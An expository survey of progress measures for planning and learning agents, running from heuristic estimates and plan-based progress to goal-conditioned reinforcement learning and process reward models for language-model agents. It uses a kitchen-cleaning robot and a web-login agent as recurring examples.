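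How a problem is written down also matters. Block-stacking has no local minima if the robot moves blocks directly from place to place, but exit distances can be arbitrarily long if the task includes an arm that picks blocks up and puts them down. In one of Hoffmann's examples, the arm is holding C, B is on A, and the goal is B on the table with C on top. The robot has to put C down first. But the relaxed plan stacks C on B and then lifts B out from underneath, because B's top still counts as clear. Putting C down therefore raises the estimate from 3 to 4.

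These proofs concern an ideal estimate that FF only approximates, so Hoffmann also tested the estimate FF actually computes on states sampled from 20 of the domains. He looked for states from which every route to the goal makes the estimate rise at some point. In 11 of the 13 domains where the ideal estimate has no local minima, he found no such states in 220 of 230 groups of test problems, and they made up at most 5% of the sampled states in each of the other groups. The two exceptions were Grid, a domain about keys and locked squares, where the share reached 62.4%, and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where nearly all sampled states in the larger problems were of this kind.

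The results explain FF's success on these benchmarks well, but they don't show how often the estimate would mislead a robot elsewhere. Researchers wrote the benchmarks to test planners, Hoffmann considered only solvable problems, and he and Nebel had used several of the same domains while developing FF. The 12 easiest domains are even easy enough for a cruder estimate, the plain count of unmet goals, which also has fixed exit distances there, although longer ones. In Logistics, a domain about parcels, trucks and planes, it can take 12 steps to satisfy one more goal, whereas FF with the ideal estimate never needs to look more than 2 steps ahead. Hoffmann regards it as a coincidence that the two estimates have fixed exit distances in the same domains.

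### Progress along a plan

All of these measures are meant to track the distance to the goal. In 1995, the roboticist Michael Erdmann proposed measuring progress relative to a chosen plan instead. He wanted to know how little a robot has to sense to do a task, and concluded that it needs only enough information to pick an action that makes progress. The designer first finds a plan, then defines a measure of how much of the task remains under that plan, and finally works out the states in which each action makes progress.

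*Every Action-Based Sensor* (McFassel and Shell, 2020) restates the conditions for a progress measure. The measure assigns each state a number that is 0 only at the goal and falls with every step of every possible run of the plan. A lower number therefore means more progress, as with the cost-to-go.

The number of steps left in a plan and the cost-to-go can still move in opposite directions. Suppose only the sink is dirty, so one action would finish the job, but the robot plans to clean the fridge, the floor, the counters and the sink, and then empty the garbage. As it follows the plan, the number of steps left goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, while the cost-to-go goes 1, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Cleaning the fridge is progress through the plan, although it takes the robot three steps further from a clean kitchen.

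The extra freedom can be useful when a robot can't follow the shortest path. McFassel and Shell describe a building with seven regions, where the robot can sense only brightness and whether a certain landmark is in view. Two regions look identical to it, but the shortest plan requires a different action in each. A longer, Z-shaped plan leads away from the goal for a while but uses the same action in both regions, so the robot can follow it with the sensors it has.

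Some plans that always work have no such measure. McFassel and Shell combine the Z-shaped route with its mirror image and let the robot choose one at random at the start. One route passes through region d before region e, and the other passes through e before d, so the number for d would have to be both higher and lower than the number for e. They call this a crossover and prove that a plan has a progress measure exactly when it has no crossovers. Without crossovers, one can order the states and number them backwards from the goal. A robot following the combined plan has to remember which route it chose, because its current location alone doesn't determine which direction counts as progress.

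A plan-based measure tracks whether the robot is keeping to its plan, but not whether the plan is any good. In the example with the dirty sink, a filter that allowed every action counted as progress under the plan would let the robot empty a clean fridge onto a clean counter.

### Goals that are partly achieved

The measures so far help an agent reach one goal. An agent with several goals also has to decide which to work on and when to stop. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents face these decisions. They are programs that keep explicit records of what they believe, what they want and which plans they have committed to. Most of them treat a goal as either complete or incomplete. An alternative is to give each goal a progress metric and a minimum value at which the goal counts as achieved.

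In *Quantifying the Completeness of Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues show two ways to compute how complete an agent's goal is. One measures effort by the resources the agent has used, and the other measures accomplishment by the effects it has brought about. Their example is a Mars rover that has to examine a rock, drive to a canyon and survey it.

For effort, the agent divides what it has used of each resource by that amount plus what it still expects to need, and then averages over the resources. After examining the rock, the rover has used 1 drill bit, 40 units of memory and 150 seconds. It will need at least 120 more units of memory and 480 more seconds, and no more drill bits. Its completeness is therefore

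(1/1 + 40/160 + 150/630) / 3 = 49.6%.

In the worst case, the rover will need another drill bit, 150 units of memory and 860 seconds, and the same calculation gives 28.6%. The range is wide because it hasn't yet decided how to examine its next target. The calculation also gives a drill bit as much weight as all the time or all the memory, though Thangarajah and colleagues note that designers could add weights.

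To measure accomplishment, the agent computes how far each effect required by the goal has moved from its starting value to its target value, then averages the results. An effect can be partly achieved, as when the rover has scanned 60% of a canyon. Surveying the canyon requires a list of targets and a measurement of one of them, so the goal is 50% complete once the list exists. If the agent also counts positioning the rover's arm, a side effect of every available plan, then one of three effects is complete, or 33%. If it adds effects that only some plans produce, one of five is complete, or 20%.

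Neither calculation reliably shows how near the goal is. In the kitchen with the dirty fridge, five of the six conditions hold from the start, so their distance from starting value to target is zero and the formula for effects divides by zero. Counting only the condition that was unmet at the start would avoid this, but the goal would then count as 100% complete as soon as the fridge was clean, with four jobs still to do. Thangarajah and colleagues recognise that effects can be undone, but they leave the problem for later work.

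The resource formula handles the fridge example better. If each action takes one minute and time is the only resource, each step of the shortest plan raises completeness by 20 percentage points. But if a robot first spends a minute polishing the clean sink, it still needs five more, so the formula gives it a completeness of 1/6, or about 17%, even though it is no closer to the goal.

A measure of completeness can still support decisions that a yes-or-no goal can't. If dusk is approaching, the rover can stop looking for targets once it has scanned enough of the canyon, and use the remaining time to examine one. When two goals conflict, Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that an agent may continue with the more complete one. The time and other resources still needed seem a better guide than the percentage complete. A job that is 10% complete with two minutes left may deserve priority over one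 that is 90% complete with an hour left.

Thangarajah and colleagues implemented the calculations in about 300 lines of code and found that these added negligible running time in the rover example. The team didn't test whether agents make better decisions with these figures. *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) extends the approach to maintenance goals, where the agent has to keep something true, such as the counters being clear all evening.

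Partial satisfaction also gives the principal a minimum to specify. If guests arrive in ten minutes, the robot may have to stop with the floor 80% clean, and the instruction "clean the kitchen" doesn't include a minimum for judging whether that is good enough.

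## Choosing actions for a given goal in reinforcement learning

A planner can estimate the distance to a goal because it has a description of what each action does. A robot in a real kitchen often has only a record of its past actions and their results. Its goal may also change from day to day, for example from a clean kitchen to an empty sink. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning addresses both problems by learning one policy and one value function that take the goal as an input.

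### One policy for many goals

A goal-conditioned decision process is an MDP with a set of goals, each with its own reward function. The states, the actions and the probabilities of each next state are the same for every goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code that the agent takes as input, paired with a function that measures how well the agent has achieved the goal. For a fully clean kitchen, the code could be a string of six ones and the function could check Parmar's six conditions.

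The policy π(a|s,g) is the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The value V(s,g) is the expected return from s under that goal. The kitchen with the dirty fridge therefore has a lower value if the principal wants everything clean than if she wants only clean surfaces.

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an early algorithm of this kind, DG-learning, for goals that keep changing. The agent could use what it learned about one goal to help it with others. In a fairly large artificial world with random events, DG-learning outperformed Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values from experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) later described a single function trained to estimate V(s,g) and to generalise over goals as well as states. The system learns a list of numbers, called an embedding,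 for each state and each goal, and computes the value from the two embeddings. A robot that has practised cleaning the floor and cleaning the counters might then reasonably estimate the value of states when the goal is to do both.

### Learning from goals reached by accident

Such a function still needs examples of success, and an untrained robot rarely produces any. If the robot receives a reward only when all six conditions hold, nearly all its early attempts look like equal failures. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The shot failed, but it shows how to score if the net is further to the right.

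Their method, hindsight relabeling, works as follows:

1. The robot pursues a goal g and records each step as a state, an action and the next state.
2. It stores every step together with g and the reward that g gives for it.
3. It picks another goal, g′, that the run did achieve. The simplest choice is the state in which the run ended. *GCHR* (2025) gives the more general rule that any state from the current step to the end of the run can supply the new goal.
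4. It stores the same steps again with g′ in place of g, and recalculates the rewards.
5. It trains on both sets of records.

Suppose only the fridge is dirty and the goal is a fully clean kitchen. The robot cleans the fridge, the floor and the counters, and the run ends with a dirty sink and some garbage. The run fails under the original goal, but the same three actions would have succeeded if the goal had been the kitchen's final state. The robot can learn from them how to clean a fridge without leaving the floor and counters dirty.

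The relabeling is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do to the kitchen. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabeling on a row of n switches. Each action flips one switch, and the goal is a random pattern. A standard deep-learning method solved the task only up to 13 switches, but with relabeling it solved the task up to 50 switches, a length with about a quadrillion possible patterns. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the resulting policies worked on a physical arm.

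### When value measures distance

In much of this work, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal, and the task then ends. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, write the value in terms of the arrival time T, the number of steps until the agent reaches g:

V(s,g) = the expected value of γ^T, with γ^∞ = 0.

An agent that never arrives therefore gets nothing. This is called the hitting-time form. It has one more factor of γ than the earlier kitchen example, but that factor is the same for every route, so it doesn't change how routes compare.

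In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the best policy takes a shortest route. If d(s,g) is the length of that route, then

V\*(s,g) = γ^d(s,g).

Since γ is less than 1, the state with the highest value is also the closest to the goal. The logarithm of a value to base γ gives the distance d in steps. This distance is the cost-to-go from the earlier sections, with the goal as an extra input.

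These distances obey the triangle inequality, which holds that going through a particular intermediate state w can't be shorter than the best route overall:

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g).

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) also gives the equivalent rule for values, V\*(s,g) ≥ V\*(s,w) × V\*(w,g). The two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route. In the kitchen with the dirty fridge, the state just after the robot cleans the fridge is on a shortest route, one step from the start and four from the goal. If the robot instead starts by scrubbing the clean stove and dirties the floor, it has used one step and is still five steps from the goal.

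These distances can depend on the direction of travel. In a spotless kitchen, cleaning the fridge takes one step but makes a mess that takes four steps to clear up. No action in Parmar's kitchen makes the fridge dirty, so the robot can reach a clean kitchen from some states that it can't return to. A quasimetric is a function that is never negative, is zero from a state to itself and obeys the triangle inequality, but needn't be symmetric.

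Recent methods use this structure to learn long routes from recordings of short ones. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) describes a 2023 method called Quasimetric RL, which uses a neural network that can represent only quasimetrics. Training makes the predicted distances between states as large as possible while keeping the distance for each recorded step at or below 1. If the recordings include each of the five steps from the dirty fridge to the clean kitchen, the triangle inequality keeps the predicted distance between them at or below 5. With enough data, the prediction rises until it equals the length of the shortest route. The five steps may come from five different runs, and researchers call combining them "stitching".

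Measuring progress one step at a time can miss steps that are useful only in combination. For example, a robot that can only turn and drive forwards or backwards can't move straight sideways, but if it turns, drives forward, turns back and reverses, it ends up slightly to one side. To account for such manoeuvres, Yamada and colleagues train the distance using estimates of where the robot can get in a short period, not just in a single instant. They add a separate condition for walls and other obstacles. On OGBench, a benchmark of simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks with recorded data, their method mostly outperformed Quasimetric RL.

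Long routes are also hard because their estimates depend on estimates for their parts, so errors add up. Jeon and Lee repeatedly cut each recorded route in half until only single steps remain, then train on the shortest pieces first. A route of 1,000 steps then needs about 10 levels of estimates built on other estimates, instead of up to 1,000. On OGBench's five hardest long tasks, this raised the best average success rate from 55% to 64%.

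Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to choose actions with a short learned distance to the goal while staying close to the actions in the recordings. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps. It also enabled a physical robot arm to combine tasks that the recordings showed only separately.

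### A fast route that may never arrive

When chance affects the outcome, a higher value no longer always means fewer expected steps. Suppose the robot with the dirty fridge can also use a steam cleaner. With probability 0.7, the steam cleaner cleans the whole kitchen in one step. Otherwise it ruins the counters, and the kitchen can never be clean again.

| Option | Result | Value with γ = 0.9 | Expected arrival time |
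|---|---|---|---|
| Usual routine | Clean after 5 steps | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 | 5 steps |
| Steam cleaner | Clean after 1 step with probability 0.7, otherwise never | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | Infinite |

The robot picks the steam cleaner because its value is higher. A value of 0.63 converts to a distance of about 4.4 steps, although the robot will reach the goal after one step or not at all. The choice also depends on γ, and the robot would pick the usual routine if γ were above about 0.915.

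Whether the gamble is a mistake depends on what γ stands for. If the robot really has a one-in-ten chance of losing power during each action, before the action takes effect, it will finish the usual routine 59% of the time but succeed with the steam cleaner 63% of the time. But designers often choose γ because it makes learning work well. In that case, the robot accepts a 30% risk of ruining the counters to save four steps, even though nobody has decided that the time is worth the risk.

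Minimising the expected number of steps isn't a good general remedy. Any chance of never reaching the goal makes that number infinite, so this rule would exclude both the steam cleaner and one that failed only once in a million uses. One could instead compare the chances of ever reaching the goal, as the next section explains.

Chance also causes errors in methods that join recorded steps together. Chowdhury and colleagues show that one such rule gives each state the value of the luckiest route in the data. If a single recording shows the steam cleaner working, the rule treats the clean kitchen as one step away and gives the action a value of 0.9 instead of 0.63. Their own example is a teleporter that is equally likely to lead to a place one step from the goal or ten steps away. With γ = 0.99, the rule gives a distance of 2 steps, while the true value corresponds to 6.4. More data doesn't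 help, because the rule treats the lucky result as something the agent can choose.

Relabeling can introduce the same bias because it takes the new goal from what happened after the action. A run in which the steam cleaner worked becomes an example of reaching a clean kitchen, but one in which it ruined the counters is recorded as a success at reaching a kitchen with ruined counters rather than as a failure to clean the kitchen.

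The triangle inequality for values still holds when outcomes are random, so joining two correct values can't by itself produce an overestimate. The error comes from the single steps, so Chowdhury and colleagues add a one-step estimate that averages over the possible next states and give less weight to relabeled goals that depended on a lucky outcome. Their method had the highest average success rate of the methods they compared on 19 OGBench tasks, some with random outcomes and some without.

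### Marking which facts matter

When relabeling uses a whole state as the goal, the goal can include details that the principal doesn't care about. Suppose the robot has cleaned the kitchen and left the mop in the hall, but the goal state has the mop in the closet. The robot would treat the job as unfinished, even though the principal doesn't care where the mop is. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this problem in their robot-arm tasks by defining the goal as the object's position alone. But a designer has to make that choice before training, and the resulting policy can't switch to other kinds of goals, such as the object's rotation.

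Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, make the choice part of the input. Their method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, combines a reference state with a query, a string of ones and zeros with one digit for each variable. A one means that the variable has to match the reference state, and a zero means that it can take any value. The goal set for reference state g and query q is

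G(g,q) = all states that match g on every variable marked 1 in q.

A state that the robot reaches is a success for every goal set that contains it. In Parmar's kitchen, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 queries with at least one 1, so each state the robot reaches is an example of success for 63 goals. Ordinary relabeling with whole states uses only the goal whose query has all six digits equal to 1.

In training, the method takes a recorded step, picks a reference state and draws a random query. It replaces the unmarked variables in the goal input with learned placeholders and checks whether the step reached the goal set. For continuous variables such as positions, a close enough match counts. The underlying learning algorithm then updates as usual. A user can later change what counts as success by changing the query, without retraining.

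Vélez García and colleagues tested this with five learning algorithms on OGBench. Their standard version draws queries without any information about what the variables mean. They compared it with whole-state goals and with an "oracle" version, in which the designers specified before training which variables the official task used.

| Average success rate | Whole-state goals | Random queries in training | Oracle |
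|---|---|---|---|
| Five robot-arm tasks | 24.5% | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| PointMaze | 47.2% | 47.5% | 47.6% |

The robot-arm tasks depend mainly on where objects end up, but the full state also includes the arm's joints, its speed and its gripper. PointMaze served as a control because its state contains almost nothing irrelevant for the queries to remove. The lack of change there suggests that the gains on the other tasks came from ignoring irrelevant variables.

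Results were less consistent in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a place in a maze. The queries should have helped here too, because the position of the robot's legs doesn't matter, but the average success rate over the five algorithms fell from about 55% to 50%. One algorithm's rate rose from 18% to 44%, while two others' fell from 82% to 54% and from 61% to 30%. Ignoring irrelevant variables therefore doesn't always make up for the extra difficulty of learning many kinds of goals at once.

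### A successful run with no visible progress

One of the five algorithms estimates the number of steps left, and Vélez García and colleagues plotted its estimates during a successful run in which the arm moved a cube to its target. With whole-state goals, the estimate stayed near its maximum throughout, even as the cube arrived, because the arm, the gripper and the cube's rotation still didn't match the reference state. With a query for the cube's position, the estimate fell as the cube approached the target, closely following the oracle's. This was a single illustrative run, but it shows how a progress measure can miss progress on the task when its goal includes irrelevant details.

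The team then gave seven different queries to one model trained on recordings of an arm and a single cube. They used the same test goals for the model trained on whole states.

| What has to match | Whole-state goals | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube's rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube's position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper's position | 78% | 98% |
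| Gripper's position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper's position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

Cube rotation remained hard, and goals that specified only position and rotation gave a much worse result than whole-state goals. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the data may contain too few useful examples, or that the variables may interfere with each other in training. A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the whole-state model was trained on the same data. The test was also lenient, since a run counted as a success if it met the goal at any moment, even if the cube then moved away.

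A query works well for the mop, because a zero means that its location doesn't matter. But someone has to know which digits to set. If the principal forgets about the medicine in the fridge, the medicine also gets a zero, and the robot will treat throwing it out as harmless. A single query also can't express that she wants a particular table set if the robot doesn't know which one. That requires several candidate goals, the subject of a later section.

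### Puzzles in which close is far

Even with the right goal, a learned distance can rank states badly. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among six trained policies. Every few steps, it simulates where each policy would lead, scores the predicted states with a value function and follows the highest-scoring policy. Across 18 OGBench datasets, it succeeded 58% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the best single policy on each dataset.

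The system needs a good way to score how close a state is to the goal, and Quan and colleagues tried two. One is the straight-line distance between learned embeddings of the state and the goal. The other is a neural network that takes both the state and the goal as input and outputs a value, with no built-in notion of distance.

| Success rate | Embedding distance | Direct value |
|---|---|---|
| Large AntMaze | 91% | 28% |
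| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 13% | 100% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 17% | 51% |

In the button puzzles, pressing a button switches it and its neighbours, and the goal is a particular pattern. Quan and colleagues point out that the number of presses needed doesn't consistently rise with the embedding distance. Suppose each press on a 3 × 3 grid switches a button and those directly above, below and beside it. If the centre and its four neighbours are all wrong, one press of the centre fixes them. If only a corner is wrong, the shortest solution takes five presses, so a pattern that looks more like the goal can need more presses to reach it.

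This is consistent with the mathematics of quasimetrics. The true number of presses obeys the triangle inequality, and a table could list it for every pair of patterns, but this particular embedding hasn't captured it. A smooth distance is a reasonable guess in a maze, where nearby places usually need similar routes, whereas one button can change the whole solution to a puzzle.

A designer can check a score before relying on it. Quan and colleagues took pairs of states from different recorded runs that reached the same goal, and counted how often a score favoured the state that reached it sooner. On a task with two cubes, the embedding distance was right for 75% of pairs and the direct value for 63%. On the 4 × 4 puzzle, the embedding distance was right for 70% and the direct value for 82%. In all four datasets they checked, the score that ranked more pairs correctly also led to more successes.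 However, the test measures agreement with the recorded times, which may come from slow or lucky runs. High agreement also doesn't guarantee success, since the embedding distance had a success rate of only 17% on the 4 × 4 puzzle.

Scores from different policies aren't directly comparable. When Quan and colleagues let three of the policies each use their own value function, the system mostly chose the policy with the most optimistic estimates. In the large AntMaze, it kept choosing a policy that succeeds 19% of the time over one that succeeds 90%. The three value functions were meant to estimate the same quantity, but a high estimate from one of them reflected its optimistic bias more than the robot's distance from the goal.

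## Progress as a change in the chance of success

A learned value estimates how good a state is, while the advantage from the first section evaluates a single step. If the only reward is 1 for eventual success, with no discounting, the value V(s) is the agent's chance of success from state s, and Q(s,a) is its chance if it takes action a there. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is then the expected change in that chance, which is the progress the step makes.

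### A detour to the login page

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that must log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page is a detour, like cleaning the fridge, because the agent has to leave the page it wants to comment on and then return to it.

The following numbers are invented. The agent has a limited number of steps, so wasting them reduces its chance of success. Half the time, its first step is to open the login page, and after that it succeeds with probability 0.55. Otherwise it starts typing the comment, which the site deletes when the agent logs in, and it succeeds with probability 0.25. Its chance of success before the first step is therefore 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.40. Opening the login page raises this to 0.55.

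| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the login page | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Start typing without logging in | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Scroll idly, once logged in | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Open the login page without a password | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

The idle scroll leaves the agent with the highest chance of success but neither raises nor lowers that chance, assuming the agent has steps to spare. Opening the login page is progress because it raises the chance of success, although the agent is still much less likely to succeed than the one that is scrolling.

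The last row describes a different agent, which has no password. The site publishes about one in ten comments from guests, so this agent has a 0.10 chance if it stays on the page. On the login page, it usually guesses passwords until it runs out of steps. The click that helped the first agent therefore lowers this one's chance of success. Progress depends on which agent acts next, so a record of the click and the two pages isn't enough to determine whether the click was progress.

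Chance adds a complication, because the site may be down. Suppose the login page loads nine times out of ten, which raises the first agent's chance to 0.60, and otherwise its chance falls to 0.10. The average is still 0.55. The observed change splits into two parts:

V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [V(s′) − Q(s,a)],

where s′ is the state the agent ends up in. The first bracket is progress, +0.15 whether or not the page loads. The second is luck, +0.05 if it loads and −0.45 if it doesn't. Without chance, the second bracket is zero and progress is simply the change in value.

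### Whose chance of success?

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) made an early case for scoring a language model's steps by progress. They worked on mathematics problems, where a step is one line of a solution, and wanted scores that would both guide a search for solutions and serve as rewards in training.

Setlur and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, tries several next steps for each, and keeps only the best few results. In one of their examples, a step from a promising partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a less promising one raises it by 0.20. If the search can keep only two results and ranks them by the chance of success after each step, it keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. That chance still matters, since a hopeless solution may remain hopeless after a good step. They therefore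 score a step by the model's own chance of success after it, plus a weighted progress term.

They measure the progress term under a separate policy, which they call the prover. Rewarding the model's own progress would add nothing, because standard training already determines which steps improve the model's chances. The model's own progress is also close to zero at every step if it almost always fails.

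A very capable prover has the opposite problem. If it can finish the solution from any point, even a useless step leaves its chance of success unchanged, so good and bad steps get nearly the same score. Rewarding the *level* of a strong prover's chance is worse, because it also rewards useless steps. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

They conclude that a good prover must meet two conditions. Its chance of success must vary across the steps the model proposes, and its ranking of those steps must not conflict too much with the model's. They prove that, for an idealised training update, the guaranteed improvement grows with this variation and shrinks with the conflict. A prover can meet both conditions without being better than the model.

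One way to build a prover is to let the model try K times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the selection is perfect, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The effect of K depends on the task's difficulty, as the login example and an invented harder task show.

| Attempts (K) | Progress when p rises from 0.02 to 0.05 | Progress when p rises from 0.40 to 0.55 |
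|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On the hard task, more attempts make progress easier to see until the prover almost always succeeds. On the login task, even four attempts make progress harder to see.

Setlur and colleagues tested these ideas with Google's Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For search, four attempts generally worked best, better than 2 or 32. Beam search with the progress term was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing one by its predicted correctness, and it used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. The 9-billion model was a better prover for the 27-billion model than the larger model itself. Adding progress as an extra reward in training raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on final answers alone and required about a sixth as many samples.

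These results support choosing a prover by how much it helps in training, but such a prover may not be suitable for judging an agent during a task. For example, a prover that has a password might recommend the login page to an agent that doesn't have it. The condition about conflicting rankings limits such mistakes on average, but it doesn't rule them out at any particular step.

### AgentPRM

A process reward model scores each step of a task instead of only the result. Xi and colleagues trained one, AgentPRM, for agents that shop on a simulated website, move through a grid world or craft items in a text game. For each step, AgentPRM outputs an estimate of Q, which they call the step's promise. Progress is the difference between the outputs for two consecutive steps. This relies on their assumption that the environment is deterministic, which makes the chance of success before a step equal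 to the chance just after the previous step.

Training penalises errors in both quantities:

loss = ½ × (error in promise)² + (error in progress)².

A model with perfect estimates of promise would also get progress right, so the second term matters only because estimates are imperfect. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.40 before opening the login page and 0.55 after. One model estimates 0.50 and 0.65, and another estimates 0.50 and 0.45. Every estimate is off by 0.10, so the promise term is the same for both models. The progress term penalises only the second model, because the first gets the increase of 0.15 exactly right while the second makes a helpful step look harmful.

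The training data must include an estimate of Q for every step. A common method runs the agent 16 times from each step and labels the step 1 if *any* run succeeds. This is equivalent to using a prover with 16 attempts and perfect selection. In the login example, the probability of getting a label of 1 would be above 0.999 both before and after the click, so the labels would hardly show the progress.

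AgentPRM avoids the extra runs by using temporal-difference learning, which corrects earlier predictions using later ones. The target for a step is the model's prediction for the previous step plus a weighted sum of the changes in its predictions from then on, with later changes counting less. For the last step, the target is the actual result. Over repeated updates, information about success or failure spreads back to earlier steps. On the WebShop shopping task, the 16-run method used 1.9 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) as AgentPRM. Its success rate in the largest beam search was 70.5%, compared with 76.0% for AgentPRM.

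Xi and colleagues compared AgentPRM with a model that predicts only the outcome and with one that assigns the final result to every step. The figures below are for a 3-billion-parameter agent using beam search, which kept 8 candidates at a time and tried 8 actions from each.

| Task | Outcome model | Step model without progress | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (success) | 57.0% | 54.5% | 76.0% |
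| TextCraft (success) | 43.3% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| BabyAI (average reward, out of 100) | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |

AgentPRM also has better training targets, so the table alone doesn't show that the progress term caused the gains. Xi and colleagues therefore retrained it without the progress term, and its results on the agent tasks fell with every sampling method they tried. The search still ranks candidates by promise, AgentPRM's single output. The progress term improves the estimates, but the search doesn't favour a large improvement over a high level, unlike Setlur and colleagues' combined score.

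### Asking the agent how far along it is

A method that needs less computation is to ask the agent to estimate its progress as a percentage before each action. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on WebShop and found that it lowered the success rates of both agents tested, from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one run, the agent put its progress at 80% because it thought it had selected a colour that was only listed as available.

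The researchers then showed the agents examples of completed runs, in which the same model had estimated the progress at each step after learning the result. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random percentages and made-up explanations gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so some of the gain came from seeing the runs at all, and informative estimates added about two percentage points.

Hindsight estimates also mix progress with luck. An assessor who knows that the site was down may score the decision to open the login page poorly, even though it was right. Ma and colleagues note that progress has no objective ground truth in such tasks. This is true of an estimate like "80% complete", but an agent's chance of success is well defined once its policy and the environment are fixed. One could estimate that chance by running the agent many times from the same state, if the environment allows it.

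### Reading progress off a trained model

Repeated runs are often impossible because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs neither repeated runs nor a separately trained scorer. It compares how likely a language model is to take an action after reinforcement learning with how likely the reference, the version from which training started, is to take the same action. If training made the action more likely, the action counts as progress.

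The justification starts from a common way of training language models, which rewards good results but charges the model for moving away from the reference π_ref. At each step, the model receives

r(s,a) − β log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)],

where β sets the size of the charge. The average charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write Ṽ and Q̃ for the optimal values with future charges included. Q̃(s,a) is the reward for a plus the expected Ṽ of the next state, and leaves out the charge for a itself. The derivation then runs as follows:

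1. In each state, the best policy maximises the average of Q̃(s,a) − β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] over its own actions, with probabilities that sum to 1.
2. Solving this gives π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q̃(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
3. Taking logarithms gives β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q̃(s,a) − β log Z(s).
4. Putting this back into step 1 leaves β log Z(s) for every action, so that is the value of the state, Ṽ(s).

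Therefore

β log[π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q̃(s,a) − Ṽ(s) = Ã(s,a).

Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward, but that works only when each action has one possible result. The ratio can recover the advantage even when an action has several possible results, because Q̃ already averages over them.

In the login example, suppose training can change only the first move, the reference is the agent before training, and β is 0.1. The trained agent then opens the login page first with probability 0.953 instead of 0.5. The progress advantage of opening the page is 0.1 × log(0.953/0.5) ≈ +0.064, and that of typing first is 0.1 × log(0.047/0.5) ≈ −0.236. These advantages equal the moves' chances of success, 0.55 and 0.25, minus Ṽ, which is about 0.486.

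The first section showed that no action can have a positive optimal advantage, but one does here because Ṽ includes the penalty for leaving the reference, which lowers the baseline. Oh and colleagues describe the measure as a comparison with the average action, but the baseline is 0.486, while the trained agent's average chance of success is 0.536. A rarely chosen third action with a 0.50 chance of success would get a positive score despite being worse than what the agent usually does. Zero is therefore a poor cutoff for a filter, even when the theory holds exactly.

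### Choosing runs, predicting failure and finding errors

A language model chooses one token at a time, so the formula gives a score for each token. Oh and colleagues combined these into scores for steps and whole runs, for example by taking the mean or the minimum. They tried 25 combinations and reported the best one for each setting.

In the first test, each agent attempted every task eight times, and the score was used to pick one of the eight attempts. The table gives average success rates over four benchmarks of tool use, shopping and customer service.

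| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best competing score | 33.6% | 55.8% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

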